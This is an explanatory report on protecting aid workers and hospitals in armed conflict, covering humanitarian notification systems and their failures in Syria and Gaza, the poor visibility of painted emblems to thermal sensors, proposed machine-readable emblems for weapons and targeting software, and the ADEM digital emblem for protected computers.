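Coordinates in a standard format can still mark the wrong building, and the format would not have made anyone in Southern Command send the WCK annex to the brigade. CNA proposes measuring how many messages an army receives, what share it acknowledges and how long it takes. These figures would reveal a liaison office that ignores messages. But an office could acknowledge every message promptly without informing the units carrying out attacks, such as drone crews, so an army would also need to record when those units received the information.

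Binskin's recommendations for Gaza deal more directly with what went wrong there. He suggested reliable live communication between aid groups and the CLA, markings visible by day and night, and sharing the vehicles' GPS positions with the army. He acknowledged that this would require a lot of trust.

### The record in Syria and Gaza

The New York Times compiled a list of 182 notified sites in Syria from the records of five relief groups and the public statements of others. Russian or Syrian attacks damaged 27 of them (15%), all hospitals or clinics, between April and December 2019. Local journalists and relief groups had also recorded at least 69 attacks on notified sites since October 2015. Just Security dates the damage to the 27 sites to 2020, but the Times article describes a Russian veto on 20 December as recent and the war as almost nine years old, which points to 2019.

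In Gaza, Human Rights Watch (2024) identified eight attacks on aid convoys and buildings whose locations aid groups had given to Israel. The attacks killed at least 15 people and injured at least 16. Human Rights Watch compared the groups' accounts with photographs, satellite images and, in one case, a UN inspection report. Israel did not answer its letter about the attacks, but had given explanations for most of them elsewhere. The groups in the table include UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and Medical Aid for Palestinians (MAP), a British charity.

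| Date | What came under attack | Deaths | What Israel had received | Israel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | MSF convoy | 2 | Planned movement and news of its return | None given to MSF |
| 9 December 2023 | UNRWA guest house | 0 | Coordinates, most recently that day | An error |
| 8 January 2024 | MSF shelter | 1 | Coordinates, sent regularly | Denial, then collateral damage |
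| 18 January 2024 | Guest house of MAP and the International Rescue Committee | 0 | Coordinates, sent twice | Six different accounts |
| 5 February 2024 | UNRWA food convoy | 0 | Planned movement and arrival at a holding point | Acknowledged the attack and promised prevention |
| 20 February 2024 | MSF guest house | 2 | Coordinates | "Terror activity" in the building |
| 8 March 2024 | Home of an Anera employee | At least 3 | Coordinates and photographs | A Hamas target |
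| 1 April 2024 | WCK convoy | 7 | Vehicles, people and route | Mistaken identity |

### How notifications fail

Data can go missing at any handover. Usually, the aid group has a confirmation and headquarters has the entry, but the unit that fired has no record. The WCK and Kunduz attacks both fit this pattern. In Yemen, according to independent experts cited by Just Security, the coalition's field commanders "routinely failed to consult" notification data before approving attacks. Errors can also start with the sender. After questions from The New York Times, one organisation in Syria checked its entries and found that 14 of the 19 were wrong. A pharmacist had logged the original locations, and OCHA had held the list for eight months without anyone contacting the organisation to correct it.

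Video and radio recordings can reveal misidentification by showing what the crew thought it was looking at. Misidentification often happens when data is missing, because an officer who has never heard of a convoy has less reason to doubt that gunmen have hijacked it. Binskin thought confirmation bias had probably made the WCK mistake worse. A visible marking could still prevent an attack at this stage if the drone's camera can detect it.

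Deliberate attacks are harder to prove, since aid groups rarely see the attacker's orders. Signs of intent include repeated strikes, precise hits, the absence of any military target nearby, and an attack that goes ahead after a direct appeal, though even this last sign can be ambiguous. In December 2015 the Saudi-led coalition bombed an MSF clinic in Taiz, Yemen, which had a logo on its roof and was on the no-strike list. MSF had contacted its military liaison when airstrikes hit the neighbourhood. CNA still treats the coalition as having tried to comply with the law, but considers dozens of Syrian and Russian airstrikes on medical facilities apparently deliberate or reckless.

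An army may also know that aid workers are in a building and attack it because it believes a militant is there too. The Israeli military said that the strike on the Anera employee's home targeted a Hamas member who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times' *Israel's failure to hold its fire on aid groups* describes precise damage to the top floor and almost none to the houses around it. If the officers knew about Anera's emails, the notification had reached the right people, and the dispute would be about whether the target was lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

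Outsiders often cannot tell these failures apart. Christopher Lockyear, the secretary general of MSF, said the pattern of attacks in Gaza was "either intentional or indicative of reckless incompetence".

### Sites struck and sites spared

These counts show that notification does not guarantee safety. They cannot show whether it helps, because they leave out the attacks that armies called off. If 30% of similar Syrian hospitals outside the system had been attacked in the same eight months, the 15% rate among notified sites would suggest that notification halved the risk. If only 10% had been attacked, notification might have increased the risk. The New York Times had no such comparison group, and a fair one would be hard to find because the hospitals in most danger may have been the most eager to join.

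There is no total to compare with the eight attacks on the Gaza list. Israel says it has safeguarded thousands of humanitarian convoys, which would make the three attacks on convoys a very small share. But that figure doesn't cover buildings, which were hit in the other five attacks, and many of the convoys that arrived safely may never have been in danger.

The most informative number would be how often officers cancelled an attack because they found the target on a list. Only the armed forces could supply it, and CNA's proposed measures do not include it. An army whose checks work would benefit from publishing it. Until one does, individual cases are better evidence than the totals, because an investigator can trace a particular message and find out where it stopped being passed on.

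### Cases and reforms since 2024

The International Rescue Committee (2026) reports that at least 350 aid workers were killed in 2025. Aerial bombardment caused 68% of the 186 deaths in Gaza, while small-arms fire caused most of the 71 in Sudan, according to Global Issues' *Aid workers under fire as drones reshape warfare* (2026). Coordinates can help a planner who picks targets on a map avoid aid workers, but they offer much less protection against a gunman at a roadblock. The totals include aid workers whether or not their employers had notified the warring parties.

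The same uncertainty affects many recent incidents. In early October 2026 an airstrike in South Kordofan, Sudan, hit two trucks carrying food for the World Food Programme (WFP) and killed a driver. The agency said the trucks were clearly marked, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). allAfrica also reported that an attack on another WFP convoy in the same state had injured drivers five weeks earlier. Marking a truck is different from notifying armed forces about it, so neither attack counts as a failed notification without evidence of what WFP had sent and to whom.

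On 21 November 2026 an Israeli strike killed three people in Gaza City in a vehicle carrying WCK papers and food, according to Reuters' *Israeli strike kills three in vehicle distributing aid in Gaza, witnesses say* (2026). WCK said the vehicle was not affiliated with it. If that is right, WCK would have had no reason to notify Israel about the journey, and the case provides little evidence about whether notification works.

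Legal Action Worldwide reported that a Lebanese Red Cross centre was attacked in April 2026, one day after a drone strike killed a Red Cross volunteer. From October 2021 to March 2022, the UN and the Lebanese army used an informal notification system to plan fuel deliveries under army escort, OCHA told Bebbington and colleagues. In Ukraine, where OCHA runs a formal notification system, 25 aid workers died between 2023 and 2025, according to UN figures in Newsday.

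After the WCK attack, Israel adjusted who may approve strikes, briefed commanders on the lessons and set up a joint cell where the CLA, Southern Command and aid groups coordinate. Binskin found the cell still at an early stage when he visited in May 2024. The Norwegian Refugee Council complained that aid agencies still had no consistent confirmation of receipt, no two-way communication and no sign that the army used their information.

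Wes Bryant, who joined a Pentagon office on civilian harm in 2024, told the Associated Press (Frankel) that people there knew the US military's no-strike list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

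The outdated data behind the Minab school strike came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. The agency's records still labelled the school as part of the naval base, although between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off, public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, recorded at least 157 people killed in the strike.

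*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review, which blamed the strike on outdated data, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some targeting experts nevertheless want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check could also use aid groups' notifications. It might have caught the Minab school, which had been visible online for years, but someone would still need time to look at the alerts.

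### Objections to notification

Some Syrian doctors feared that attackers would use a list of hospitals to target them. Munzer al-Khalil, who ran the health directorate in Idlib, told The New York Times that after medical facilities shared their coordinates, the bombing became "more precise" and more destructive. Some medical organisations stayed out of the Syrian system because of similar fears. Relief workers including Fadi al-Dairi, whose charity supported 53 notified sites, assumed that Russian and Syrian forces could find the hospitals without the list.

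The newspaper's findings partly support al-Dairi. The hospital whose entry was 765 metres off still came under attack, so the attackers cannot have relied on that entry to find it. This doesn't rule out misuse of other entries. Even if the list did little harm, hospitals gained little from sharing it with forces that were bombing them anyway, except evidence that those forces knew the hospitals' locations. Many hospitals had no real choice, because donors would not support medical facilities that stayed outside the system.

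Gillard accepts that notification may be the wrong choice where a warring party is likely to abuse it. Partly because of this concern, aid organisations in Yemen reminded the Houthis of their legal obligations instead of setting up a system for notifying them.

Armies may also treat notification as a condition of protection. In 2022, the Saudi-led coalition defended an attack on a detention facility in Yemen by saying that nobody had notified it of the site. That defence fails in law because protection does not depend on notification, and Gillard advises organisers to make this clear to the warring parties and the press from the start.

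For convoys, a request for acknowledgement can turn into a request for permission. The UN has contributed to this because its security rules in some countries forbid staff to travel until the notified party acknowledges the notification. Gillard thinks the process should end once the aid group has sent the date and route, but CNA wants armies to acknowledge messages because aid groups otherwise don't know whether anyone received them. An automatic receipt would meet both concerns, as long as aid groups don't have to wait for it before setting off.

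### Documenting a breach

OCHA passes on notifications but does not investigate attacks on notified sites, so an aid group needs to keep its own evidence. Just Security proposes a central portal for reporting such incidents, preferably run by OCHA. A report could include:

- when and how the group sent its notification, and to whom
- any reply from the warring party
- the date, time and place of the attack
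- an account of what happened, including deaths, injuries and damage

Much of the best evidence predates the attacks. Anera kept emails in which Israeli officials confirmed that the location of its employee's home was being "processed" in their system. A month before the attack on the guest house of MAP and the International Rescue Committee, an aid worker texted an Israeli military official to check that the house was still safe, and the official replied "yes". After the attack, UN bomb experts inspected the site and concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made 1,000-pound bomb. This cast doubt on one of Israel's six explanations, that the object was a piece of an aircraft's fuselage.

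With the aid group's consent, the portal's operator could send each report to the warring party. It could also publish anonymous totals so that small local organisations would be counted too. Just Security recommends that the armed force first investigate itself and tell aid groups what it has changed. It cites the US response to Kunduz, in which the military changed its targeting procedures, published a report, compensated victims and gave MSF $5.7 million for a new hospital.

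If an armed force refuses to correct itself, Just Security recommends an outside investigation, such as a UN board of inquiry. The board the UN set up for Syria in 2019 planned to examine only seven of the dozens of attacks since April that year. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, told The New York Times that notification can work if a "very noisy" investigation follows each attack, so that those who might attack expect consequences.

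A liaison office's receipt would not be enough to prosecute an individual officer, because it shows only that the army had the coordinates.

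## Making physical emblems recognisable to targeting software

If a notification never reaches the unit that fires, a marking on the roof may be the last chance to prevent a mistaken attack. Modern War Institute's *Could Emerging Technologies Have Helped to Avoid the Tragic Killing* explains that the logos on the WCK vehicles in Gaza failed because they did not show up on the drone's infrared sensors. In Iraq, some American pilots attacked troops on their own side because the troops' orange panels did not show up on infrared sensors either. Others had no infrared sensors and attacked friendly troops who carried infrared markers. The article recommends markings that combine visible and infrared signals.

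### Why sensors miss a painted cross

A thermal camera detects differences in temperature, not colour. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) explains that the red and white parts of a painted sign are usually the same temperature, so the camera cannot distinguish the cross from its background. The ICRC and the Swiss army had found this in field tests in 1989 and 1990. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports that observers with a thermal camera could not make out the cross or crescent on any of eight test boards, even from 50 metres. On the ambulances tested, engine heat hid the crosses.

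Night-vision sights that amplify faint light worked better, but the results depended on the paint. At 50 metres, observers could not see a fluorescent red cross sticker on one ambulance, but the painted crosses on another were perfectly clear.

Even by day, the emblems were hard to see from far away. Observers in the air could no longer recognise a flag 5 metres across with the naked eye at 3 km, or see one 10 metres across at 5 km. The one-metre cross on an ambulance was already invisible at 1 km, the shortest distance tested. The weather was ideal, which Cauderay says happens on only about 20% of days. The observers were looking down at about 20 degrees, as a pilot normally would, and they saw somewhat better from directly overhead.

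These tests used human observers and the sensors of the time, so the distances do not apply to a modern drone with a zoom lens. Software still needs enough pixels to recognise the emblem. The crosses on the one-metre test boards had arms 20 cm wide. If each pixel covers 25 cm of ground, an arm is narrower than a pixel, and the cross may appear as a pinkish blur.

The ICRC also tested crosses made of adhesive tape that reflects thermal radiation. The tape works best when it faces the sky, which is usually colder than the roof, so the cross appears at a different temperature from its background. In November 1995, a Swiss army aircraft with a thermal camera flew over four taped flags, 2 to 10 metres across, on a roof. Loye called the results "very encouraging", although dew made the crosses harder to see during the night. An earlier test on a lifeboat went badly in continuous rain and thick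 cloud, and only slightly better once the cloud lifted. Tape seems useful for a hospital roof but unreliable in bad weather, when pilots may depend most on their thermal cameras.

### The electronic signals in Annex I

The light and radio signals that states adopted in 1977 are the oldest machine-readable protective signs. Annex I to Additional Protocol I sets out the rules for them. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) reproduces the version of the annex that took effect in 1994.

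Medical aircraft are the only aircraft that may use a blue light flashing 60 to 100 times a minute. Non-medical ground vehicles may also use flashing blue lights unless the warring parties agree otherwise, so software cannot assume that a vehicle with one is an ambulance.

The radio signal is a priority call followed by a message in English giving the medical transport's position, the number and type of vehicles, the route and the expected times. An aid group's convoy notification contains much the same information, but anyone listening on the frequency receives the radio message directly rather than through a headquarters.

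Aircraft can also identify themselves by *secondary surveillance radar*, which sends a query that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The authorities assign a code to the medical aircraft and notify all the warring parties, whose computers can then compare each reply with a list. Any transponder can send any code, however, so a match does not prove that the aircraft is medical. To identify itself to submarines, a hospital ship can transmit the letters YYY in Morse code under water, followed by its call sign.

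Nobody appears to have published current figures on how many medical aircraft and ships use these signals. Older evidence suggests that the blue light, at least, was adopted slowly. In the Swiss tests it was recognisable at up to 10 km at dusk and at night, but by day it was recognisable only at up to 1.5 km, far short of the recommended 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km). Cauderay knew of only one manufacturer that had developed such a light, and thought the market was probably too small for others.

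Sweden rejected the revised rules on the blue light in 1993. Its experts warned that blue glass domes absorb more heat than other colours and could shatter in the cold air at high altitude, as had happened in field experiments. Sweden also pointed out that almost no country had a fleet of aircraft reserved for the wounded, so most would have to requisition ordinary planes in wartime and change all their lights. It rejected the radio rules as well, because the signal might block emergency frequencies, and considered transponders safer.

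Annex I also advises painting the red part of the emblem over black primer so that infrared instruments can identify it. This probably helps only with infrared close to visible light, since the thermal camera did not show the cross on Cauderay's test board with red paint over a black base either. The annex invites states, and warring parties in particular, to agree on additional signals as technology develops. Two armies could therefore adopt thermal tape or a new radio signal without a new treaty.

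### An emblem for autonomous weapons

A long-range missile may have no human operator who can see the target just before impact. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, therefore propose an emblem that the weapon itself could detect. Most of them work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. For a hospital, their system would work as follows:

1. A beacon at the hospital sends out a radar signal, which the approaching weapon receives.
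2. The weapon calculates where the beacon is, using the signal and its own GPS position.
3. It asks a database whether a protected facility is registered at that position.
4. If so, it sends a radio query to an RFID tag at the hospital, a chip that replies with stored data.
5. When the tag answers, the weapon stops its attack and leaves the protected zone.

Each check makes a false alarm less likely but adds a way to miss a real hospital. The weapon may be unable to reach the database, in which case the paper suggests a person could decide. The last check also comes very late, because Hinck and colleagues estimate the range of RFID at a few metres to about 2 km. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 km in eight seconds.

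The plan for people on the move is less convincing. Wounded soldiers and mobile medical teams cannot carry a radar beacon, so the paper suggests putting tags on all portable weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to add tags to the weapons they already own. A fighter could also get protection by removing the tag.

Another suggestion is to train software to recognise wounded or surrendering people from their posture. The ICRC considers this extremely difficult for a machine because a person's status depends heavily on context and can change quickly.

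Hinck and colleagues would make emblems hard to fake by giving each one a digital certificate, like those that browsers use to check websites. They prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC to a blockchain, since rival parties would still have to agree on a blockchain's rules. A standard certificate is one to two kilobytes, while a passive RFID tag holds about one kilobyte, so a certificate stored on a tag might have to be smaller.

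The authority could revoke a misused emblem, or all the emblems of the side that misused it. Revoking them all might deter misuse, but it would also remove the emblem from hospitals that the law still protects.

Hinck and colleagues worry most about misuse that nobody notices. If fighters paint a red cross on an arms store, someone can photograph it and cause a public outcry, but a radio signal can't be photographed. A drone with limited communications might detect an emblem and spare the target without its operators ever finding out. Even if they did, they might struggle to establish whether the emblem was genuine. Armies would then have little reason to trust the system and might not install it. Those that did could switch it off and blame a software failure. An attacker could also jam a hospital's beacon.

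A drone that returns to base could keep a log of every target it spared, which investigators could check later. A missile that destroys itself would have to transmit its log first. An army could use these logs to find out how often the other side misuses the emblem, though neither method would reveal a false emblem in time to attack the target.

The proposal is still only a design, although a later version, *A next generation protective emblem*, has appeared in the ICRC's academic journal. It would also require every participating army to add new equipment to its weapons. Teaching existing software to recognise existing emblems would be a much smaller change.

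### No requirement to test for emblems

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that the US military is neglecting this smaller step. A Pentagon directive requires legal review of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers, and it has no clear standard for measuring whether the software does. According to the article, this software is trained on combat data, mainly to detect threats, and emblems either "appear to be absent from training sets" or the models treat them as background noise.

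That last claim is an inference, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The article also offers a reason why untrained software might not just overlook aid workers but mistake them for military personnel. Their convoys, armoured vehicles, guarded compounds, heavy use of communications equipment and contact with armed groups can all resemble military activity.

The article asks the Pentagon to introduce pass/fail tests that software fails if it recommends a strike when a protective emblem is present. Before using a system in a new region, commanders would have to confirm that it had been validated for the humanitarian organisations working there. The article also proposes that the ICRC set up a working group on training data and standards, possibly with OCHA, and that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents that harmed civilians,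 even if their output was only advice to a human.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes the related demand that states verifiably demonstrate that their use of targeting tools complies with the law, instead of leaving the public to trust companies' assurances.

Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC appears to have replied publicly to the Just Security article. The ICRC is discussing with technology companies how AI systems could support compliance with IHL, but it does not mention emblem recognition in its published answers on military AI. It does warn there that AI is especially prone to failure when opponents try to deceive it.

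### What a useful test would measure

There seem to be no published tests of emblem detection with error rates. The closest is a demonstration in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), in which Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, marked the red crosses on tents and trucks in video of a mobile military hospital. This one successful example shows that detection is possible, but not how often the software would miss a cross in haze or at a steep angle.

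A pass/fail test also needs many trials. To be 95% confident that software misses fewer than 1% of emblems, testers would need 299 independent trials with no misses (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). They would need a separate series for each sensor and range of conditions, because they can't infer how the software performs with a thermal camera from good results in daylight.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed targets display a real emblem, and the software detects 95% of emblems but also flags 1% of unmarked targets. It would flag about 109 targets, of which only nine or ten would have an emblem. If each flag cancelled a strike, commanders would probably turn the software off. If each flag instead sent the image to a person, reviewers would check about 1% of the targets and could prevent nine or ten attacks on marked sites.

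### False emblems and human checks

Devitt and colleagues defend emblem recognition as a safety net for cases where the software detects a cross that a person has missed. They propose a limited system, MinAI, that recognises only what it must not attack. The military drawback is that it may sometimes call off a lawful strike. They expect honest errors of this kind to be infrequent but give no rate, and they suggest new legal restrictions related to perfidy for enemies who cause such errors deliberately.

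Fighters would gain most from a false emblem if emblems stopped weapons automatically, as the cross-frequency design allows. They could then protect an arms store with red paint or a stolen beacon. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that a person could probably still tell a protected building from one misusing the emblem. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) instead suggests that the software alert the operator or the chain of command. A false emblem would then protect the arms store only until someone checked it.

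Such a check can work. In August 2025, the Israeli military said it had seen armed men in aid workers' vests around a vehicle with WCK insignia in Gaza. According to Particle News' *IDF Strike Kills Five Armed Operatives Posing as World Central Kitchen Staff*, the army contacted WCK through its liaison office, confirmed that the vehicle was not the charity's, and then attacked. WCK condemned the impersonation. But in April 2024, the army had asked about gunmen near a real WCK convoy and attacked before the question was settled. An alert would help little if operators did not wait for the answer.

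Just Security acknowledges that fighters may misuse emblems, but argues that an enemy's crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. That is right in law, but software could pass the test Just Security proposes by silently dropping every marked site from its recommendations. This would spare real hospitals but also hide false emblems. A better test would require the software to flag each marked site and record the emblem. That would also address part of Hinck and colleagues' worry, because someone would learn what the software had found.

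An alert of this kind looks like a feasible precaution with ordinary daylight cameras. The detection software already exists, and checking a few targets again is a small burden compared with the harm of bombing a hospital. Making the alert work with thermal cameras is harder, because the hospital would also need a marking that shows up on them.

Even a perfect emblem detector would miss many of the people it should help. An article in Just Security describes a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after the military mistook water jugs for explosives. The article does not mention an emblem on the aid worker's car. Schools do not normally display a red cross, so emblem recognition would probably not have prevented the Minab school strike. An article in Lawfare blames that strike on the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection",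 whether or not AI was involved.

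## Publishing a digital emblem for protected computers

A military hacker working on a hospital's servers from another country can't see the red cross on its roof. The hacker sees network addresses, domain names and the software a machine runs, which may not reveal that the machine holds patient records. The ICRC began looking for a digital equivalent of the red cross in 2020, with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) describes the first two years of that work, which included consultations with 44 experts from 16 countries.

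### The gap the ICRC set out to fill

Rodenhäuser and colleagues use an invented war to show how an emblem could help law-abiding attackers avoid harming protected systems by mistake. The country of Banksia writes malware that spreads by itself through the software its enemy uses to manage military supplies. While scouting, Banksia's operators find the same software on systems marked with a digital emblem. They investigate and learn that the systems belong to a hospital, so their commander tells the programmers to make the malware skip any system with the emblem.

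The self-spreading malware WannaCry and NotPetya infected computers indiscriminately around the world, reaching hospitals and affecting medical services in several countries. An emblem would have helped only if the people who wrote the malware had cared enough to look for it.

It is less clear whether the emblem should also warn off people who only want to copy data. In early 2022, the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, according to Swissinfo. Later that year, Rodenhäuser and colleagues wrote that the emblem would signal protection only against disruption and destruction, which seems to leave out copying data. In 2026, D'Cunha and Vignati counted compromising an ICRC database as a violation of IHL.

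A hospital also depends on power and water systems, which generally may not be marked with the red cross, painted or digital. An attack on those systems could shut down the hospital even if attackers spared its own servers.

### Four designs and the choice of ADEM

The 2022 report compares four designs. The first is a label in the domain name. A protected organisation would get a name with a special ending, such as icrc.emblem, which both people and software could read. One name would cover the whole organisation, and its staff would not have to install anything. But ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names, would have to create the new ending, and some organisation would have to decide, quickly and without political bias, who could use it. Removing a name would also take time, because computers across the internet keep copies of recent lookups. Domain names do not travel with the data,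 so the label would not be visible to a network that passes on a hospital's messages.

A marked network address would solve that last problem. IP addresses are the numbers that computers use to reach each other, and hospitals would use ones from a range reserved for protected organisations. Every message carries these addresses, and attackers already check them. However, an organisation would have to hand out the addresses, and withdrawing one would usually take up to 24 hours. Several devices also often share one public address. Rodenhäuser and colleagues expected negotiations over giving addresses a legal meaning to be "complex and contentious".

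The simplest design is a standard file on each protected machine. The file is easy to create and to misuse, and attackers would see it only after breaking in. Adding a file to some medical devices could invalidate their certification or licence.

ADEM, the Authentic Digital Emblem, uses signed statements similar to the certificates that browsers check. A hospital signs a statement that a particular computer is protected, and authorities sign further statements vouching for the hospital. An attacker can then decide which authorities to believe. The main new risk is that someone might steal a hospital's signing key or break into an authority and issue false endorsements. Hackers have attacked companies that issue web certificates, including DigiNotar and Comodo, to obtain false certificates.

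The ICRC says only that ADEM best met its operational and legal requirements. The comparison suggests a more specific reason, that ADEM does not need a new central organisation. D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no international body should control or authorise individual uses of the emblem, just as none does for the painted cross. Whoever ran the registry for a special domain ending or address range could refuse a hospital in rebel-held territory, or come under pressure to do so. A hospital using ADEM could instead seek an endorsement from the armed group that controls the area, from the other side, or from an international organisation that both sides trust.

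ADEM is more complex than a file or a domain name, which makes it harder to use for medical organisations in a war, as they often have old equipment and few technical staff. Most of the experts wanted an emblem that was easy and cheap to set up, maintain and remove. Many also thought that a combination of designs would work best, and ADEM partly provides one because it can deliver its signed statements through the domain name system.

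### Issuing an ADEM emblem

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft for the IETF dated 15 January 2026, sets out the format. Felix Linker, a researcher at ETH Zurich, is ADEM's lead designer. Each signed statement, called a *token*, is either an emblem, which marks a computer, or an endorsement, which vouches for an organisation and its key.

The hospital first has to identify what it is marking, using either a domain name or an address in IPv6, the newer format for IP addresses. The draft also provides a way to write older addresses in that format. An asterisk covers a domain and everything under it, so *\*.example.com* includes both example.com and records.example.com. An emblem for a domain name marks every address the name leads to.

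It then writes the emblem. The table below explains the example in Linker's draft as if it came from an invented hospital, with the website example.com, that wants to mark the server holding its patient records. The draft gives times in seconds since the start of 1970, which the table converts to dates.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES512 | The method used for the signature |
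| jwk | A public key, left blank in the example | Anyone can use this key to check the signature |
| cty | adem-emb | The token is an emblem, not an endorsement |
| ver | Missing, but should be v1 | The version of the format |
| iat ("issued at") | 1672916137 | The hospital issued the emblem on 5 January 2023, at 10:55:37 UTC |
| nbf ("not before") | 1672916137 | The emblem is valid from the same moment |
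| exp ("expires") | 1675590932 | It expires on 5 February 2023, at 09:55:32 UTC |
| iss ("issuer") | https://example.com | The hospital, identified by its website |
| assets | [2001:0db8:582:ae33::29] | The address of the patient-records server |
| prp ("purpose") | protective | The hospital is claiming legal protection for the server |
| dst ("distribution") | icmp | The hospital may send out the emblem only through ICMP, a protocol for error and test messages |

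Linker's draft requires the version field, but its example omits it, so a hospital that copied the example would have to add "v1". The other possible purpose is "indicative". Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations use the painted emblem this way to show who they are, without claiming protection in war.

The emblem expires after just under 31 days. This limits the damage if someone steals the signing key, but the hospital would have to issue a new emblem every month to keep the server marked. In practice, it would need software that does this automatically and keeps working through power cuts and staff shortages.

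#### Keys and endorsements

Anyone can write a token that mentions a hospital's website, so the hospital also has to prove that the key is its own. It creates a main pair of keys, called its *root key*, with a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. The hospital then gets a web certificate for two addresses under its domain. Both contain "adem-configuration", and one also contains a fingerprint of the root key, a short code calculated from it.

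The certificate must appear in the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of web certificates. The hospital therefore cannot later deny having used the key, or secretly give different keys to different people. Its website must also contain enough information for a stranger to identify the organisation.

Next, the hospital asks an authority, such as the defence ministry, for an endorsement. If the ministry agrees, it signs a token confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. This endorsement contains the names of the ministry and the hospital, the fingerprint of the hospital's key, the certificate's location in the logs and an expiry date. It also specifies whether the hospital may use its key to endorse other keys.

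That last permission lets the hospital keep its root key offline and use it to endorse a second key, which signs the monthly emblems. The hospital could limit the second key to its own addresses, so that a thief could use it to mark the hospital's servers but not an army's.

The ministry can set similar limits in its own endorsement, and a careless limit could leave a genuine emblem without a valid endorsement. If the ministry allowed emblems to last up to 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), its endorsement would not cover the example, which lasts 2,674,795 seconds. A limit of 31 days would cover it with about an hour to spare. The endorsement would also fail if the ministry restricted it to *\*.example.com*, even if a name under example.com pointed to the address the example marks, because the draft does not compare addresses with domain names.

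A hospital under attack may not have time for these steps, so for emergencies the draft also allows emblems signed with a key that has no connection to a website, if the hospital can tell others about the key in some other way. The draft allows unsigned emblems too, though an attacker has little reason to believe them.

#### Publishing the tokens

The hospital publishes the emblem together with its endorsements. The draft lists three channels for this: the domain name system, ICMP, and UDP (a way of sending data without first setting up a connection). It does not explain how to send tokens through any of them, so a hospital's IT staff could not yet build a working emblem from the draft alone.

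The 2022 version of ADEM listed TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, instead of UDP. Rodenhäuser and colleagues noted that TLS would be difficult because both the hospital and the attackers would have to adapt their software, which may be why it is no longer on the list. They also warned against relying on ICMP alone because it does not guarantee delivery. The example permits only ICMP, so a real hospital would probably want to allow the domain name system as well.

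### What DIEM requires

DIEM, the IETF's working group on digital emblems, covers more than the red cross. Fainchtein and colleagues, who are drafting its requirements, also consider emblems for diplomatic pouches, hazardous waste, chemicals in transit and journalists' equipment. Some of their requirements apply to all of these emblems, and others only to some.

#### Format and discovery

Every emblem must contain its type and what it marks, and may contain an issuer and dates. Linker's example marks a bare IP address, so it would not meet the group's current requirement for a full domain name. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that emblems under international humanitarian law (IHL) would benefit from other ways of being found.

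Every standard must also explain how a validator can check whether something has an emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which already stores the network address for each name. The hospital would add its emblem to the entry for records.example.com. Anyone planning an operation against that server would query DNS for emblem records under that name and receive the token. The hospital would not have to change the server itself, which helps if the server runs software that staff cannot modify.

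An attacker who has only an IP address would first have to find a domain name for it, and there may not be one. The DNS method could therefore work well for a hospital's public website but badly for a bedside patient monitor.

The standards must also settle whether a server has to answer every request for an emblem, and whether everyone who asks must get the same answer. A hospital might want to show its emblem to armies but hide it from criminals. To do that, it would need to know who was asking, and armies want to look for an emblem without revealing who they are.

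#### Removal without trace

Once a hospital removes an emblem used under IHL, nobody should be able to find out that the hospital ever had one. Letting the emblem expire is not enough, because the expired token still shows which server it marked and who signed it.

No design can make an attacker delete a saved copy of an emblem. Rodenhäuser and colleagues accepted in 2022 that other people could record an emblem's use, as they can with a painted cross. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require each standard that offers removal to specify under what conditions it is acceptable for someone to learn of the emblem after its removal.

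Under ADEM, the certificate for the hospital's root key stays in the public logs, with "adem-configuration" in its name. Anyone reading the logs can tell that the hospital prepared to issue emblems, but not which servers it marked. To hide this preparation, the hospital would have to do without the certificate, which would give armies less reason to trust its emblem.

#### No central authority

Unlike other emblems, those under IHL must also work without a central authority that governs their use or distribution. ADEM meets this requirement in the sense that any state or organisation can endorse a hospital and each army can choose whose endorsements to accept.

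The hospital still needs a domain name and a web certificate. A government that controls the country's domain names might be able to take away the name of a hospital in rebel territory, and the hospital's emblem would then lose its link to a website. The hospital could avoid this by registering a name abroad before the war.

#### Working without internet access

The general architecture must allow for offline validators and must not require every emblem to use DNS. For example, a customs officer checking a diplomatic pouch may have no connection. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that a chip could be attached to a marked object, although the group's current charter does not cover emblems that identify an object only by their location.

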